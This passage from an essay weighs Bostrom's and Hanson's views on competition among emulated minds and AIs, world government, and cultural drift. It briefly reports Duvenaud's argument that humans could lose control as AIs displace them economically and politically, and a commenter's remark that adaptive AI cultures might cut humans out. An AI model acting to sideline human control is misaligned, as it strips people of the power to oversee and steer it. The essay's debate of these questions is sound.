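There may be a middle way. In a footnote, Bostrom suggests that individuals could make "safety pacts". Before changing its own mind, an upload could appoint a trusted agent, perhaps a copy of itself, with the power to reverse the change if the earlier self wouldn't have approved. If an em costs $100 a year to run, waking the earlier copy for an hour each month would cost only about 14 cents a year, plus storage. A society could do the same by storing a sample of its early citizens and letting them review proposed changes. They might reject some improvements, as the citizens of 1700 would have, but they could be given the chance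 to study the new way of life first, as Hanson recommends.

Whether to risk a singleton depends on how bad a failed one would be and how good the competitive future is likely to be. In this invented example, the best achievable future is worth 100, an empty one 0, and a singleton that works well 80. The table shows how likely the singleton must be to work well to justify the risk.

| If the singleton fails | Competitive future worth 10 | Competitive future worth 50 |
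|---|---|---|
| It stagnates (worth 5) | 7% | 60% |
| It becomes a permanent tyranny (worth −100) | 61% | 83% |

Someone who expects a bleak em world and thinks a singleton would at worst stagnate should support one even if its chance of success is poor, while someone who expects contented ems and fears a tyrant should want to be very confident of success first. Hanson and Bostrom could therefore agree about how risky a world government is and still disagree about whether to have one.

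Carlsmith cautiously sides with Bostrom. He thinks the best futures would require substantial limits on competition, at least against locust-like values. He allows that a world of locusts might be less empty than it sounds, since they would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and any mind that can reflect on itself may be conscious. But he thinks we shouldn't simply go ahead with unlimited competition, because it could plausibly be really bad.

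People may also lose the power to decide. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argued in an interview recorded in August 2025 that humans could lose control of the future even if every AI did exactly what it was told. They would become economically obsolete and then lose political influence, while machines increasingly shaped culture. If he is right, humans who waited to see how competition turned out might by then be too weak to constrain it.

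### Hanson's fear of too little selection

Hanson has recently become alarmed about changing values too, but for a different reason. He told The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025) that he began by studying falling fertility and decided after about eight months that the underlying problem was culture. He uses the term "cultural drift" for change that selection no longer keeps in check.

According to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of a talk Hanson gave in 2024, he thinks evolution between species matters more than evolution within them, and that the same is true of cultures. In the 1700s, he says, there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures. Most were wary of change, and war, famine and disease destroyed the ones that worked badly. Since then they have merged into something close to a single world culture, which is rich enough to survive its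 mistakes and admires people who change it. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he calls cultural evolution our species' superpower and says we have broken it.

Low fertility is Hanson's clearest example of a maladaptive change, one that makes a culture less likely to last. He compares it with falling birth rates in ancient Greece and Rome, and expects our civilisation to peak soon and then decline.

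This is in tension with his older argument that groups with large families, such as the Hutterites, will eventually make up most of the population. If such groups keep growing, selection between cultures hasn't stopped. But it may be slow, and it would favor people whose values many of us would reject, so it would do little to reassure anyone who wants modern culture to survive.

Hanson's diagnosis gives him a further reason to distrust a singleton. In *Staying Like Foragers*, he writes that few people in the farming era thought they could or should influence the course of history, whereas people today see themselves as part of one big world whose problems clever elites should talk through. A world government that protected our values would be the extreme form of this attitude. If a single culture with no rivals is already drifting towards decline, such a government, which would also have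 no rivals, could make the decline permanent.

### Ems as a cure

In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson says he has become slightly more optimistic, provided ems or broadly human-level AI arrive before our civilisation falls. He argues that most people don't want capitalism to control much more of human life, but seem willing to let it control AI. Competition among AIs or ems could then select cultures strongly enough to end cultural drift.

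Hanson sees two ways people might prevent competition from changing their descendants' values. If they loved AIs too much, they might protect them from markets as they protect humans. If they feared AIs too much, they might pass laws that tied them to human culture. Bostrom's taxes and subsidies would do much the same to ems. Bostrom recommends them because they would limit how far competition changes values, and Hanson now opposes them for almost exactly that reason.

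Hanson has also accused people who worry about AI risk of treating AIs as alien and seeking too much control over future values. In an essay on this critique, Carlsmith finds parts of it implausible but thinks Hanson has identified a real discomfort. Hanson returned to the theme in a September 2026 post, "Don't Other AIs".

Hanson's favoured remedy for human culture involves more planning. In *The End of Culture*, he proposes "deliberate steering" rather than restarting natural selection between cultures by letting society collapse or breaking the world into isolated pieces. People would first have to learn how to manage cultures, perhaps by practising on companies. They would then need more competent governments, such as ones run for profit or by futarchy. In futarchy, Hanson's proposal for government, voters choose goals and betting markets are used to choose the policies most likely to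 achieve them. Finally, people would have to care more about whether their culture will last. Markets could be used to estimate a group's future success, and its leaders would gain when the estimate rose and lose their jobs when it fell.

Hanson thinks the last step is the hardest, because few people care about their group's adaptive success. He suggests that large groups could aim for a more concrete goal that a collapse would delay, such as having a million people living in space.

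Bostrom and Hanson would both steer evolution deliberately, Bostrom by changing the competition so that it rewards what we value, and Hanson by changing people's values to ones that do better in it.

### Has Hanson changed his mind?

Hanson would still let competition select what ems care about. He wrote in 2010 that farmers' habits of stoicism and self-sacrifice might help ems adapt, and that religious ems might more easily accept deletion when a more efficient version of themselves came along. He told The Generalist that morals can help a culture win, but that he knows of no objective way to agree on the right ones.

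Hanson's attitude to other kinds of change is different. He once cited the flexibility of human culture as a reason not to single out machines, but that flexibility now frightens him. In a post quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he describes his love for his culture's songs and festivals, but says he now sees the culture as broken and can't stay loyal to it. He has more or less disowned his own culture after studying it, having earlier told others to study their descendants before disowning them. He is also readier to recommend policies than he was in *The Age of Em*.

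The new position depends heavily on the word "adaptive". A commenter on Hanson's post about AI pointed out that it can describe a culture that spreads, a culture whose members have many children, or an AI that makes money for its owner. These can conflict, since rich capitalist countries have low birth rates. Another commenter asked why humans would want more adaptive AI cultures, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out. Hanson's cure would do nothing to preserve the songs and festivals, but it could keep a civilisation on Earth going after ours had declined, which would matter a great deal to someone whose main fear is that intelligent life here will die out.
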